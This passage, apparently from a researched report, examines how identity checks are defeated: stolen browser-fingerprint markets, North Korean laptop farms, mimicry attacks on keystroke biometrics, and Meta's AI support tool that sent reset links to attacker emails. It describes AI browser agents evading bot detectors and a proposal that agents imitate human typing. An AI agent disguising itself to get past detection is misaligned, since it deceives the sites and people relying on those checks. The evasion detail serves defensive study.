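Buyers kept buying the profiles, which is the best evidence that they found them useful. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) followed the same market for 161 days. The market removed each profile from its listings once it sold, so the researchers could estimate sales at up to about 700 profiles a day and revenue at $540,000 to $715,000 over the whole period. Most profiles that sold did so soon after they were listed, and almost none sold after six days. Buyers especially wanted profiles of North American victims and profiles with cryptocurrency accounts. Some buyers may have wanted only the passwords, so the sales do not show how often the disguise got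 anyone past a login check. But Campobasso and Allodi point out that Lin and colleagues had used techniques similar to the market's successfully against real services.

### The police action against Genesis Market

On April 4, 2023, police shut down Genesis Market, one of the largest sellers of stolen profiles. The UK National Crime Agency's *Notorious criminal marketplace selling victim identities taken down in international operation* (2023) describes the operation, which involved 17 countries and was led by the FBI and the Dutch police. Genesis sold profiles for between $0.70 and several hundred dollars and gave its customers a custom browser that mimicked the victim's. According to the agency, this made logins seem to come from the victim's usual location and operating system, so they did not trigger security measures.

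Officials' figures for the size of the market differ partly because they count different things. The National Crime Agency counts more than two million people whose data Genesis had hosted. The US Department of Justice's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2023) counts more than 1.5 million infected computers since the market opened in March 2018, and more than 80 million sets of account credentials. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports in *Online market selling stolen account credentials to criminals worldwide taken down* (2023) that the stock on sale when the market was taken down came from about 460,000 devices.

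Police pursued the buyers as well as the site. They made about 120 arrests, 24 of them in the UK, and carried out more than 200 searches. American authorities seized 11 web domains. The site had offered credentials associated with the White House, the US tax authority and the Department of Defense.

None of the agencies reported how many logins succeeded because of a copied fingerprint. A buyer could also use a stolen password at a service that didn't check fingerprints, or use a stolen cookie to enter a session the victim had already opened. The arrests and sales figures show that the trade was large, but the evidence that copying a fingerprint can defeat a login check comes mainly from the experiment.

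### Do services still rely on fingerprints?

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, describes the same kind of login check still in use and adds that services typically combine fingerprints with behavioural signals and limits on repeated attempts. Against these combined checks, a thief who copied only the browser would have more left to imitate than at the weakest services in the 2022 experiment.

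It is hard to establish from outside how many services do this. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) followed the browsing of 30 people for ten weeks and found that automated surveys miss 45% of the fingerprinting sites that real users encounter. One reason is that the software can't reach pages behind a login. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Lin and colleagues' test, so the share of services that a copied fingerprint would deceive today is unknown.

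Researchers are also looking for fingerprints that are harder to copy. *CPU-Auth* (2026) proposes identifying a device by tiny differences in its hardware, which a web page can measure without special permission. The paper proposes this as one factor among several, which is sensible because the measurement still runs on a machine that the requester controls.

### Copies that contradict themselves

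A service can also check whether the parts of a fingerprint are consistent with each other. Changing one property is easy, but many others depend on it, and an imitator who overlooks any of them leaves a contradiction.

For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits by bots, programs that visit websites automatically, from 20 sellers who promised realistic visitors. Their test site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023, and about half got past each of its two commercial bot detectors. But many of the fingerprints were impossible. Real iPhones came in 12 screen resolutions, while the visitors claiming to be iPhones reported 83. One seller had promised visitors from Europe, and the IP address was European in 99.8% of requests, but the browser's time zone was European in only 56%. Requests carrying the same cookie, and so presumably from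 the same machine, reported several types of processor over time.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) mentions an earlier tool, FP-Scanner, that also looked for contradictions. Venugopalan and colleagues contributed a way to find them systematically in large amounts of data, by looking for devices that appeared in implausibly many versions. Their rules caught nearly half of the requests that had fooled each detector, so roughly a quarter of all the bot traffic still got through.

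The rules also flagged about 3% of requests from real users, probably students experimenting with tools that alter their browser's identity. That error rate matters a lot at a login page, where attacks are rare. Suppose again that one correct-password login in 1,000 is an attack, and that the rules would catch half of the attacks and flag 3% of the owners. They would flag about 60 owners for every thief. Extra checks at $0.50 each would cost about $30 for each $10,000 loss prevented, which is well worth paying, but refusing the flagged logins would lock out all 60 owners.

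The figures for account theft could be quite different, because Venugopalan and colleagues studied bots that inflate advertising revenue. Those bots invent devices, whose attributes tend to contradict each other. A complete copy of one victim's browser should have no such contradictions, because the original is consistent. The service would have to find a mismatch between the fingerprint and something it observes itself, such as an IP address on a different continent from the fingerprint's time zone. A thief using a proxy near the victim would avoid this mismatch.

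### AI agents that browse the web

By 2026, websites were also trying to recognise AI agents that operate a browser on someone's behalf. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six of these agents to test sites with various defences, including CAPTCHAs. Some agents got past every defence. However, the researchers also trained a program to identify the tool or kind of visitor behind each visit, and it was right 99.3% of the time when it used all the signals. It was right 93% of the time with the browser fingerprint alone, and 60% with only the IP address and network operator.

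Features meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to spot. The tool Crawl4AI reported an older browser version than the one it was running, but the true version was visible elsewhere in the same browser. Browser Use's cloud service normally reached the test sites through home connections, but its stealth mode used data-centre addresses with a bad reputation.

The 99.3% figure is probably too high for a real website. The human visits in the study came from the researchers' own computers, which vary far less than the public's, and the program had already been given examples from every tool it had to recognise. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students using their own computers. Browser fingerprints were of limited use because several agents shared the same one. The agents' typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them much better.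 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected only one of the seven agents.

Agents that run on the user's own computer are the hardest to recognise by their context. Fayolle and colleagues found that these agents connect from the user's IP address, and that an agent installed as a browser extension can inherit the user's cookies. Such an agent doesn't need to copy anything, because the address, the cookies and most of the fingerprint are genuine. A match on these signals correctly identifies the user's computer, but it doesn't show whether the user is operating it.

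## Real laptops in the right country: North Korea's remote workers

A company that hires remote staff it has never met can recognise a laptop it issued without knowing who is using it. North Korean programmers have exploited this to hold jobs at hundreds of American companies. They apply under the names of real Americans and have the employers send work laptops to paid helpers in the United States. The helpers keep the laptops online in their homes, which investigators call laptop farms, while the programmers operate them from abroad.

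The salaries bring in money for a government that sanctions have shut out of the US financial system. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), that government takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue.

### The prosecution of Christina Chapman

In March 2020, a stranger on LinkedIn asked Christina Chapman to be the American "face" of a company that placed foreign programmers in remote jobs. Chapman, an American who lived in Minnesota and Arizona during the scheme, worked with the programmers from about October 2020 until October 2023. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Christina Chapman*, describes what she did for them.

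The workers stole American identities or paid to borrow them. Chapman paid for accounts with online background-check services, which the workers used to test the identities before applying for jobs. They also chose their employers deliberately. One group kept online files of sample CVs, interview scripts and 59 job advertisements. Many workers got their jobs through staffing companies, so the business that gave them access to its systems often had not hired them itself.

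Once hired, the workers told their employers to send the laptops to Chapman's addresses. She logged in to the companies' networks, sometimes daily, and let the workers connect remotely. She labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity it went with. She also received the workers' pay, forged signatures on their cheques, sent the money abroad and charged monthly fees.

According to the final figures in the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme defrauded 309 US companies and two international ones, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. The employers included a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they had put the revenue at $6.8 million or more.

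Because the workers used other people's names, employers reported their wages to the tax authorities under those names, which left more than 35 people with false tax liabilities. According to prosecutors, one victim could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using the victim's Social Security number (Fortune, 2025).

Investigators searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. On July 24, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,556 that was due to go to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850.

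### Enforcement up to late 2026

Chapman's case is one of the largest of its kind that the Justice Department has charged, but there have been many others. In June 2025, the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. That November, it announced guilty pleas by four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker.

In April 2026, two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, their scheme placed workers at more than 100 companies under at least 80 stolen identities. It brought in over $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. Someone abroad also used a California defence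 contractor's laptop to access technical data under military export controls.

In the largest recent action, on October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two of whom it had arrested, and operations at more than 40 homes in Texas. The FBI seized about 187 laptops and remote-access devices. An indictment in Ohio alleges that one group earned about $3 million from more than 70 employers between 2019 and July 2025. Two weeks later, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russians and North Koreans whom it accuses of laundering such earnings (Greig, 2026).

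Investigators in the Texas operation recovered fewer than five devices per home on average, compared with more than 90 at Chapman's. This fits the FBI's observation that the North Koreans now spread their laptops over more farms, so that they lose less when investigators find a farm.

### A true signal and a false inference

The laptops in Chapman's home were the employers' own machines, and their IP addresses correctly showed that they were in the United States. These signals were true, but they supported the false inference that the workers were there too. A copied browser fingerprint, by contrast, is itself false, because it describes a machine that did not send the request.

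An employer that sees a login from a home IP address in Arizona may infer that the laptop is in Arizona, and therefore that the employee is too. A VPN or residential proxy makes the first inference wrong, because the device is somewhere else. With a laptop farm, the laptop is in Arizona but the employee is not. Better detection of disguised connections or copied fingerprints would therefore not have exposed the laptops that Chapman hosted.

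It might have helped with the 49 laptops and other devices she shipped abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. An American location would have been false for those devices. The Ohio indictment also describes workers who used VPNs and proxies. Many of the identity documents were forgeries, which a stricter check at hiring might have caught.

The table compares what common checks establish about a hosted laptop. The results follow from how each check works, not from a test.

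| Check | What it establishes | Would a hosted laptop pass? |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The connection comes from an American home | Yes |
| Round-trip time | The laptop is close enough to reply quickly | Yes |
| Device identity | This is the laptop the company issued | Yes |
| Proof of genuine hardware | The machine is real and its built-in key is intact | Yes |
| Search for remote-access tools | Somebody elsewhere may be controlling the laptop | No, if the search finds the tool |
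| Comparison of the worker's face with a reliable photo | The worker is the person named in the company's records | No, unless a stand-in appears |

Measuring round-trip time should expose a thief behind a residential proxy, but not a worker behind a hosted laptop. The laptop answers the server's request itself, so the server does not time the long connection between the laptop and the worker abroad.

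A stronger login would not solve the problem either. If the employer gives each new employee a bound credential, such as a security key, the key goes to the impostor or the helper, because the impostor is the new employee. The key then shows that the same party is logging in each time, but the employer was wrong about that party's identity from the start. A record of how the employee normally types would have the same flaw, because the typing would be the impostor's.

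Real American locations cost the North Koreans more than a proxy subscription would. In the Wang case, six American helpers received about $696,000 for hosting laptops and other services, about 14% of the $5 million the scheme earned. An American location still fails Bacharach and Gambetta's test for a secure sign, because the scheme kept most of the salary money after paying for it.

### How the schemes came to light

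The agencies did not explain in their announcements what first led them to Chapman, but they have described how they found other parts of the network. Some evidence linked one laptop farm to another. According to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024), prosecutors alleged that a Ukrainian, Oleksandr Didenko, had managed about 871 false or borrowed identities and helped run at least three American laptop farms. One of his customers had asked for a laptop to be sent from one of those farms to Chapman's.

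Employers can also catch the workers themselves. Workers linked to Chapman tried three times to get jobs at two government agencies, but the agencies' "enhanced due diligence" stopped them, according to the indictment. The agencies were Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025). Prosecutors did not describe the extra checks in that part of the indictment, so other employers cannot copy them from it.

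In the Texas operation, the security company CrowdStrike monitored its customers' networks for signs of the workers and cooperated with the FBI, according to the Justice Department. Victims of identity theft may be the first to notice the fraud, when they receive a tax form for a job they never held. In May 2024, the FBI asked these victims to contact both the employer and the bureau.

In *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025), the FBI reported that some workers held stolen data and code for ransom after their employers discovered them. An indictment unsealed in June 2025 alleges that two others stole virtual currency worth more than $900,000 from companies that had hired and trusted them.

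### What the FBI advises employers to verify

The FBI has updated its advice several times since May 2024, partly because the workers keep adapting to it.

The FBI recommended checking every remote worker in E-Verify, a government system that compares an employee's details with immigration and Social Security records. This can expose an invented person, but the details of a stolen identity match because they belong to someone who is entitled to work. According to the Chapman indictment, E-Verify also cannot compare the photograph on a driver's licence with the one the state holds. Since August 2023, employers have been able to examine documents remotely through the system, which removes one reason to meet a new employee in person.

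In 2026, the FBI suggested combining E-Verify with a US passport, several forms of identification or a live check. It says these measures make fraud harder but doesn't claim they rule it out. They also delay honest applicants, especially those without a passport.

Background checks have a similar weakness, since Chapman's associates ran their own checks on the stolen identities first. The FBI (2025) advises employers to contact former employers and universities directly, which takes longer but makes it harder to fake a career. It also advises them not to give a new hire access to company systems until the background check is complete.

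For video interviews, the same notice recommends requiring an unobscured background, asking about the view from the window and having the candidate wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt AI-generated video. The hand wave relies on a flaw that better software could remove. All three checks fail if the North Koreans hire an American to appear on camera. The FBI therefore suggests keeping images from the interview and comparing them with the person who appears in later meetings. This can catch a stand-in who leaves after the interview, but not one who attends every meeting.

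In-person checks are more demanding, and in July 2025 the FBI recommended drug tests or fingerprinting in person where possible. By October 2026, it was reporting that the North Koreans paid Americans to provide urine samples and fingerprints for them. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments, warns that stand-ins have also met employers face to face. Fingerprints taken at hiring show who does the work only if the employer checks again later, and flying remote staff in for repeated checks is expensive.

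Other advice focuses on the scheme's need for a real address or bank account. It tells employers to send laptops only to the address on an employee's identity documents, or to require proof of any other address. It also tells them to look for employees who share banking details or keep changing accounts. These checks take little effort, but they can flag honest employees who move house or change banks, and a forged document can carry the helper's address. Smaller laptop farms also make shared addresses rarer.

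Once someone has started work, the FBI advises employers to watch for unexpected remote connections and restrict who can install remote-access software. Monitoring connections is the most direct way to check whether someone elsewhere is controlling the laptop. It can still miss a connection made through separate hardware, and many companies use remote access legitimately for technical support. Limiting each employee's access to what the job requires reduces the damage any employee can do, but a programmer still needs to see the code.

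Companies that use contractors rely on staffing firms to do much of the vetting. The FBI tells these companies to audit the firms' hiring checks regularly. This adds to their workload, which they may have hoped to reduce by using contractors.

The FBI now warns that no single sign reliably identifies these workers and that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of false alarms. Lists of suspicious names can block qualified applicants and further harm people whose identities the workers stole. The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means repeating checks throughout employment and investigating when several weak signs appear together.

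An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 remote employees are impostors, and a warning sign appears for 90% of impostors and 3% of honest employees. If the company investigated everyone with the sign, it would investigate 90 impostors and about 3,000 honest people. If it waited for a second sign that was equally accurate and independent of the first, it would investigate 81 impostors and only about 90 honest people.

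Real signs overlap more than this. Someone who has just moved to another state may have a new address, a new bank and an unfamiliar internet connection, all because of the move. A company that counted these as three independent warnings would be far too confident that it had found an impostor.

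## Imitating how a person types and moves

Checks on location and hardware can't expose a hosted laptop, because they identify the machine and not the person using it. Behavioural biometrics aims to recognise the person by habits such as how they type. It can't help an employer that has only ever recorded the impostor, but a bank with months of an honest customer's typing on record may notice when someone else takes over her account.

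An imitator rarely needs to copy a person's typing or movement perfectly. Nobody types a password the same way twice, so every system has to allow for some variation, and an imitator only has to stay within that range. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), a paper on verifying people when AI can impersonate them, lists typing, mouse movements, touchscreen gestures and gait among the usable signals. It calls such behaviours hard to mimic perfectly, which may be true but doesn't rule out an imitation close enough to pass.

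### From habits to a score

When someone types a password, a script can record when each key goes down and comes up. From these times it calculates how long the person holds each key and the time between one key press and the next. An eight-character password gives eight hold times and seven intervals, or 15 numbers. Some of the systems that Amin and Di Iorio (2025) compare in *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* also use the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next.

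The system processes other movements in the same way. A touchscreen reports where a finger lands and how hard it presses, a web page can track the path of a mouse pointer, and a phone's motion sensors detect the rhythm of its owner's steps. The system reduces each movement to a list of numbers, called features.

To build a profile, the system collects samples from the owner and stores the average of each feature and the owner's typical deviation from it. It can then score a new attempt by its distance from the profile:

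$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|t_j - m_j|}{d_j}$$

Here *n* is the number of features, *t_j* is the new value of feature *j*, *m_j* is the owner's average and *d_j* is the owner's typical deviation. Suppose the owner holds a key for 100 milliseconds on average, give or take 10, and presses the next key after 150, give or take 30. An attempt with times of 120 and 180 scores 20/10 + 30/30 = 3. The hold time is off by 20 milliseconds and the interval by 30, but the hold time adds twice as much to the score because the owner varies it less.

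The system accepts the attempt if the distance is below a threshold. A system that measures similarity instead accepts scores above its threshold. The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of the owner's own attempts that it rejects. The table gives invented results for 100 attempts by the owner and 100 by strangers.

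| Threshold | Owner's attempts rejected | Strangers' attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (strict) | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 (lenient) | 1 | 20 |

At a threshold of 3, the system wrongly rejects 5% of owners' attempts and wrongly accepts 5% of attackers' attempts. Researchers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it to summarise a system's accuracy. Because attacks are rare, a system with a 5% rate would reject far more owners than attackers, so a service should respond to a poor match with an extra check rather than a refusal.

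An owner's behaviour can also vary from day to day. In *Keystroke Biometrics*, Tey, Gupta and colleagues studied 111 people and found that conditions such as background music, exercise and playing games raised the false rejection rate by an average of 3.6 to 5 percentage points. Habits can also change permanently. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes systems that compare the user with the profile throughout a session and end the session when the two no longer match. It lists changing behaviour as one of the tensions in the design. A system can update the profile as the owner changes, but it may then also add the behaviour of an intruder it failed to detect.

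### People who learned to type like someone else

In 2013, most researchers believed that typing patterns were too individual to copy. Tey, Gupta and Gao tested this in *I can be You* (2013), with 84 people playing the attackers. They scored each attempt using the distance described above, which had ranked first of 14 methods in an earlier comparison.

Each participant first typed an assigned password 200 times in their own way. Some had an easy password, and others had a harder one with capitals, a digit and punctuation. A week later, the researchers gave each participant one of ten victims to imitate. The participants practised for at least half an hour with software that showed how their rhythm differed from the victim's. At this stage they learned only the victim's average timings, which an attacker could estimate from about ten samples. The researchers then invited 14 of the best imitators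 back for more practice, this time with the victim's full profile and a cash bonus for improvement.

| Stage | False acceptance, easy password | False acceptance, harder password |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 24% | 20% |
| After practice with the victim's averages | 63% | 42% |
| 14 selected imitators with the full profile | 99% | 99% |

The second row somewhat overstates the imitators' success because it counts only each person's best 20 attempts in a row, while the first row counts all their attempts. When Tey and colleagues counted every practice attempt, the rates were 47% and 29%, and the rise for the harder password could have been chance. Sixteen of the 84 imitators got worse with practice. The 99% rate is for talented, motivated people, not the average thief, although a criminal group could select its imitators in the same way.

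Lowering the threshold to make the system stricter did not solve the problem. For one victim, the original threshold gave an equal error rate of 20%, and once her two imitators had trained, the system accepted them every time. Lowering the threshold by more than a third made the two error rates equal again, but at 70%. The system would then have rejected the victim in 70% of her logins and still accepted the imitators 70% of the time.

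One participant did not even need to practise. She matched her assigned victim in more than 80% of attempts while typing normally.

Attackers can imitate how someone types on a phone, even though phones record more and so should be harder to fool. *Mimicry Attacks on Smartphone Keystroke Authentication* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2020) describes attacks on a system that used 24 features for each pair of keys, including the position, pressure and area of each touch. The system's designers had reported an equal error rate of 3.3%. In 30 trials where attackers relied on practice alone, they learned to match the victim on the practice screen 23 times. They then failed on the victim's phone in seven of those trials, so they got in within three tries in 16 of the 30.

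Khan and colleagues then gave 30 people live guidance while they typed. In 87% of 360 attacks, the attacker got in within three tries, after about four minutes of practice on average. The attackers had major advantages, since they held the victim's phone, knew the password and had recordings of the victim's typing. The 87% also isn't directly comparable with the 3.3% because it allows three tries, but three tries cannot explain a gap that large.

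The evidence on walking is thinner. *Key Generation for Internet of Things* (2020), a survey that covers devices which recognise their owner's motion, reports that many of these systems had passed tests against imitators. But the tests took place in controlled conditions, and the survey's examples had only 20 or 30 volunteers. If one person in 50 is unusually good at imitation, a test with 20 volunteers has a two-in-three chance of including no such person.

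### Why error rates against strangers mislead

Researchers usually measure false acceptance by scoring other participants' normal typing against the owner's profile. Khan and colleagues call these participants "zero-effort" attackers, because they don't know whom they are attacking and aren't trying to resemble anyone. An equal error rate of 3.3% therefore means that about one stranger's attempt in 30 happens to look like the owner's. It doesn't measure how closely a stranger could imitate the owner on purpose. The login formula tested with LinkedIn's records similarly assumes that attackers don't adjust to their victims.

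An imitator first needs samples of the victim's typing, which a list of leaked passwords doesn't provide. But any website where people type can collect samples, much as it can collect their browser fingerprints, and a company's stored typing profiles can leak.

Some attacks also work without samples of the victim's typing. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) describes one that uses other people's typing to narrow down how the victim might type. It works well for short passwords if the system allows repeated attempts. *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (2018) tested two automated attackers that knew only the victim's username and password, and describes the more resource-intensive one as extremely effective. Strict limits on failed attempts should help against the attacks in both papers.

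Imitating someone's typing for an hour-long session may be harder than imitating it for the few seconds it takes to enter a password. *Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) argues that people can learn the rhythm of a short password by correcting one key at a time, and that touch strokes could be much harder to reproduce, though it left open whether anyone could learn to reproduce them. Khan and colleagues later showed that guided attackers could also imitate swipes, against a system designed for continuous use, but they did not test whether anyone could keep up another person's typing for a whole session.

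Checking a user's typing repeatedly during a long session might stop an average imitator but would do little against the best. If a system made ten independent checks, an imitator who passes a single check 63% of the time, like the trained typists with the easy password, would pass all ten only about 1% of the time. An imitator who passes a single check 99% of the time would pass all ten about 90% of the time.

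Repeated checks also inconvenience the owner. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting her and the service checks every minute, she has a 45% chance of at least one wrongful interruption in an hour, assuming the checks are independent. Real checks aren't, since someone who has passed one is more likely to pass the next. A service can interrupt her less by ignoring occasional failures, but then it must ignore an imitator's too. Khan and colleagues point out that people type differently in a formal email than in a chat with friends, which makes a profile of free typing less accurate and gives an imitator more room for error.

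### Typing generated by software

A program can imitate someone's typing without tiring as a person might, but early attempts at generating typing had modest results. The 2016 paper on obfuscating keystrokes describes a model that filled in a victim's typing pattern from partial observations. With at least 50 observed keystrokes, the model doubled the chance of acceptance on average compared with not trying to imitate the victim, though the chance remains low if it was low to begin with. Some victims were much easier to imitate than others.

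By 2026, software could imitate human typing well enough to defeat systems that try to establish whether a person wrote a text. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports that key timings produced by software passed five classifiers, which are programs trained to sort examples into categories. Better classifiers might catch the forged timings, but the paper points out that they can't catch a person who types out an AI's essay, because those keystrokes really are human. As with the laptops in Arizona, a genuine signal leads to a false conclusion, because key timing can't show whether the person typing also composed the sentences.

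### Telling AI agents from people

A website can detect an AI agent more easily than a bank can recognise a particular customer, because the website only has to distinguish people from software. Most current agents are easy to detect. Wang and colleagues compared browser agents with students and found that the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the page. Some agents pasted their text or filled in the field directly. Those that pressed keys did so only a few milliseconds apart, far faster than any person and with far less variation in timing.

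Agents on phones can also be recognised by how they touch the screen. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Turing Test on Screen* that the agents swiped in straight lines and ended their touches almost immediately. Trained classifiers identified the agents almost perfectly.

Combining behaviour with network signals can show which agent is visiting. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agents from each other, from people and from ordinary web crawlers without error. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical web requests, but their mouse movements and key presses differed. The study used one purpose-built website where every visitor had the same instructions, so the result probably overstates what a public site could achieve.

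Detectors do much worse on kinds of visitors that were missing from their training data. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that were trained to separate people from conventional bots, then tested on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the detectors were retrained with "agent" as a third category, they caught every agent, even when it replayed real people's pointer movements.

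That perfect score comes from a narrow test. All the agent sessions came from one model using one browser-control tool, and Choudhary and colleagues concluded that the detectors were picking up traces of the tool rather than of the model's reasoning. The test didn't include agents that control the computer in other ways. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, which isn't typical browsing, although the result held when the researchers removed the features that depended on the task.

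Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on an unfamiliar task by training it on two of their three tasks, such as shopping and booking a flight, and testing it on the third. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When the classifier used behaviour alone, its score fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser fingerprint raised it to at least 0.93. In some of the errors, the classifier mistook one agent for another, which matters less if a site's operator only wants to know whether a visitor is human.

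Most of these results concern agents that weren't trying to hide. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race once agents start to behave more like people, and other studies from 2026 have tested agents that do. When Zhu and colleagues gave phone agents more human touch behaviour, the accuracy of a simple rule based on how long a tap lasted fell from 99.8% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that combined 24 features were still right about 95% of the time against imitated swipes. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) reported that an agent built to look human passed the released detectors they tried, although the timing between its actions still differed from a person's.

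Pauses and choices may be harder to imitate than movements because they depend on how the visitor thinks. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three AI models, which completed 150 runs between them. On 13 of the tasks, the models scored about as well as the people. Given a randomly chosen person and model on those tasks, a classifier using only their scores would correctly tell which was which 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier using data on how they did the task, such as how they changed strategy after a loss, would be right 88% of the time.

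Rmus and colleagues then trained models to reproduce these human patterns. On the task they were trained for, the models differed from people by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. The gap widened to 0.66 on other tasks, still well below the 1.07 to 1.65 for untrained models. Most of the researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in such tests, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

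Outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure which visitors were human. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use in 250 survey responses, mainly by recording keystrokes and pasted text. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on one recruitment platform, Prolific, to over 80% on another, Mechanical Turk. They could not independently confirm these figures, and pasted text may be the respondent's own writing. When they gave the survey to browser agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and sometimes declined to answer a survey meant for people. Asking respondents whether they are AI is therefore an easy and useful test, but it works only if the agent answers truthfully.

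### When the owner's agent does the typing

An agent can also use a device with the owner's full permission. Suppose a bank has a profile of a customer's typing, and she asks an agent to pay a bill from her own laptop. The agent fills in the form instantly, which is very different from how she types, so the bank's system has the same evidence it would have if a thief had taken over. Zhu and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind, in which Doubao Mobile Assistant, an agent that operates a phone for its owner, triggered the security systems of apps such as WeChat. Many users had their accounts restricted.

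The bank could loosen its threshold enough to accept the agent, but then it would accept almost anybody. It could store a second profile for the agent, but the habits that Wang and colleagues measured come from the product, not the customer. People who use the same agent would have nearly the same profile, including a thief who uses it with a stolen password.

The agent could instead imitate its owner. Zhu and colleagues favour making agents behave more like humans so that platforms will stop blocking them. This would spare honest users some trouble, but a bank that accepted an agent's imitation of its customer could no longer treat typing like hers as evidence that she was present.

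An extra check sent to the customer's phone would settle the matter, but it would interrupt someone who had delegated the task to avoid the bother. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents, which often pass as their users in ways that services can't detect, should instead carry explicit permission that names both the person and the agent. The bank would then need to recognise the customer only when she grants the permission, and could ignore how the agent types.

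## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram takeovers

An AI agent may also work for the company that has to decide whom to trust. In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, built for people locked out of their accounts. The tool sent password reset links to email addresses the attackers supplied, and no part of the system checked that those addresses belonged to the accounts. The attackers therefore didn't need the victim's password or a copy of the victim's browser.

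Account recovery is harder to secure than an ordinary login because the person asking has usually lost what would prove who they are. It also frustrates honest users, and Meta had been trying to make it easier. Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant and that its recovery systems had become better at recognising an owner's usual device and "familiar locations". It released the assistant widely on March 19, 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets, and would typically respond within five seconds. Meta also began offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

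### What Meta told the states

The fullest explanation of the failure comes from letters that Meta's lawyers sent to state attorneys general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska on June 5, calls the tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that wasn't associated with the account, but a bug caused it to send the link anyway. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

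The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give the national total as 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. They list April 17 as the date the breach began and May 31 as the date it was discovered. This averages about 450 accounts a day over 45 days.

Meta's figures are probably somewhat too high for what Meta set out to count. The Nebraska letter reports 37 people in that state who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta calls the 37 an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. An owner who had changed email providers and gave the new address could have left much the same record as a thief. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta also calls the national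 total an upper bound, while this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) treats 20,225 as a minimum. Meta's reading makes more sense, given how it counted. But the total leaves out people whose passwords the attackers reset without getting in, and it would miss anyone who lost an account before April 17.

Meta says that on May 31 it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It then made everyone with a potentially affected account prove their identity before using the account again. It promised to fix the email address comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems across its apps.

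Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (June 12, 2026) that it had fixed the bug. It warned that intruders could have read their direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and might have entered linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta had told Nebraska that it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at.

### What reporters added

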